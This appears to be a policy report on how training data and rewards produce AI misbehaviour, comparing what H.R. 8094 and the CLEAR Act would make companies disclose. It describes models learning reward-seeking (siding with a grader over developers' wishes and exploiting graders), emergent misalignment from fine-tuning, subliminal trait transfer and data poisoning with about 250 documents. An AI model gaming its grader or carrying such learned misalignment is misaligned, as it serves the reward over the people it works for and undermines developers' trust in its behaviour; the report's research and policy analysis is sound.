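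A reward can accidentally teach a model the wrong behaviour. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) describe a well-known case in which an agent in a video game earned a reward for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right end of the level, so the agent learned to run right instead of looking for the coin.

A language model can learn to aim for whatever its grader will approve, which Højmark and colleagues call reward-seeking. Apollo Research's *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) explains that this is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model behaves just like a well-intentioned one whenever the grader rewards the right thing. To distinguish the two, the team fine-tuned models on synthetic documents stating that the grader would reward one behaviour while users or developers wanted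 another, then measured how often each model chose each behaviour.

They did this with versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run without safety training. Later versions sided with the grader more often. Since the versions came from a single run, they shared the same pretraining documents and differed in how much reinforcement learning they had received. A weakness of the test is that its documents state the grader's wishes outright, while a model in ordinary use would have to guess them.

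### How well the results apply to deployed models

The models that O'Brien and Tice trained are small by current standards. The largest K2-Horizon model has about 55 times as many weights and was trained on 27 times as much text. The result on biological knowledge probably carries over best to larger models, because a model can't recall facts it never learned. But a larger model might infer some of the missing facts from related ones, as Sindlinger and colleagues' small models probably did.

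The results on AI stories are less certain. Tice and colleagues had models choose between two written options, and those choices may not match what a model does when it can run programs or send emails. Their post-training also left out reinforcement learning, which commercial developers use heavily and which might weaken or reverse the effect.

Emergent misalignment occurred in GPT-4o and o3-mini, both commercial models, so model size is less of a concern here. The strongest results come from datasets made up entirely of bad answers, and the main doubt is whether developers would use such data. In mixed data, the effect depended on the share of incorrect answers. When Wang and colleagues used ordinary human-written data, broad misalignment appeared only if the fine-tuned model was slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. Accidental misalignment therefore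 seems more likely when a company fine-tunes someone else's model on a small, poorly checked dataset than in a leading developer's main training run.

Subliminal learning is also most plausible in small fine-tuning projects, especially if a company uses LoRA and trains a model on its own outputs. Poisoning results from models of up to 13 billion parameters suggest that larger size offers little protection, but the number of poisoned documents needed may not be 250 for every model or behaviour. The reward-seeking result comes from a real developer's model, but one trained without the safety training that a public release would normally have.

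### Which causes the bills would reveal

H.R. 8094's official title refers to information about "the training data and algorithms" of foundation models, but none of the eight items in the congressional text requires a company to say how it trained its model. The bill mentions reinforcement learning only to count its computing power towards the threshold for coverage. A company could therefore be covered because of its reinforcement learning without having to describe what it rewarded.

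The U.S. Senate's *CLEAR Act* (2026) defines a training dataset as a collection of material, such as text or images, along with any annotations that describe it. Companies would have to provide a notice summarising only the registered works in the dataset. These are unlikely to include lists of random numbers or AI-written advice, and a grader's scores aren't works. A notice might list a novel about a hostile computer, but not the synthetic stories that had a much larger effect in Tice's experiment.

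| Cause of the behaviour | H.R. 8094 | CLEAR Act | What else a company could disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| A filter removed biology text | Only if the FTC counts filters as data governance | At most a hint, from missing journals | Subjects it filtered and how much it removed |
| Synthetic stories about AI | Perhaps as "AI-generated text" | No | What the text was meant to teach, and when training used it |
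| A teacher model's trait | Only if the summary names the teacher | No | Teacher models and their base models |
| Harmful answers in fine-tuning | As a general category | Rarely | How it checked the answers |
| 250 poisoned documents | No | Rarely | Access for auditors to search the data |
| A grader's rewards | No | No | What the graders rewarded, and how models exploited them |

Naming the teacher models would be the easiest addition, since it takes only a few words and OpenAI already names some of its own in Europe. Companies may not always know which model wrote the synthetic text they found on the web, but they should know which models they used themselves.

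Disclosing filters and rewards needs more care. O'Brien and colleagues chose not to publish the documents their filter removed, in case someone misused them. A company could name the subjects it filtered without releasing the documents or the list of filter terms, and H.R. 8094 would let it redact details to protect public safety. Detailed reward designs may be valuable trade secrets, so companies would resist publishing them. A short account of what each grader rewarded, and of any cheating by the model that the company found, would reveal less and still help researchers decide what to test for.

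Under H.R. 8094, a company might describe how it tried to make the model follow a specification of its intended behaviour. That would be useful, but it wouldn't show what the model had learned. For example, the specification for the video game agent would have been to collect the coin, whether or not the agent had learned to do that.

Companies could also run the same behavioural tests before and after each stage of training and publish the results. H.R. 8094 requires benchmark results but not this comparison. In Tice's experiment, the comparison would have shown that post-training reversed the effect of the bad examples, which no description of the data could have shown. Researchers could use the results to decide which stage of training to investigate, but not to identify the document or reward responsible for a behaviour.
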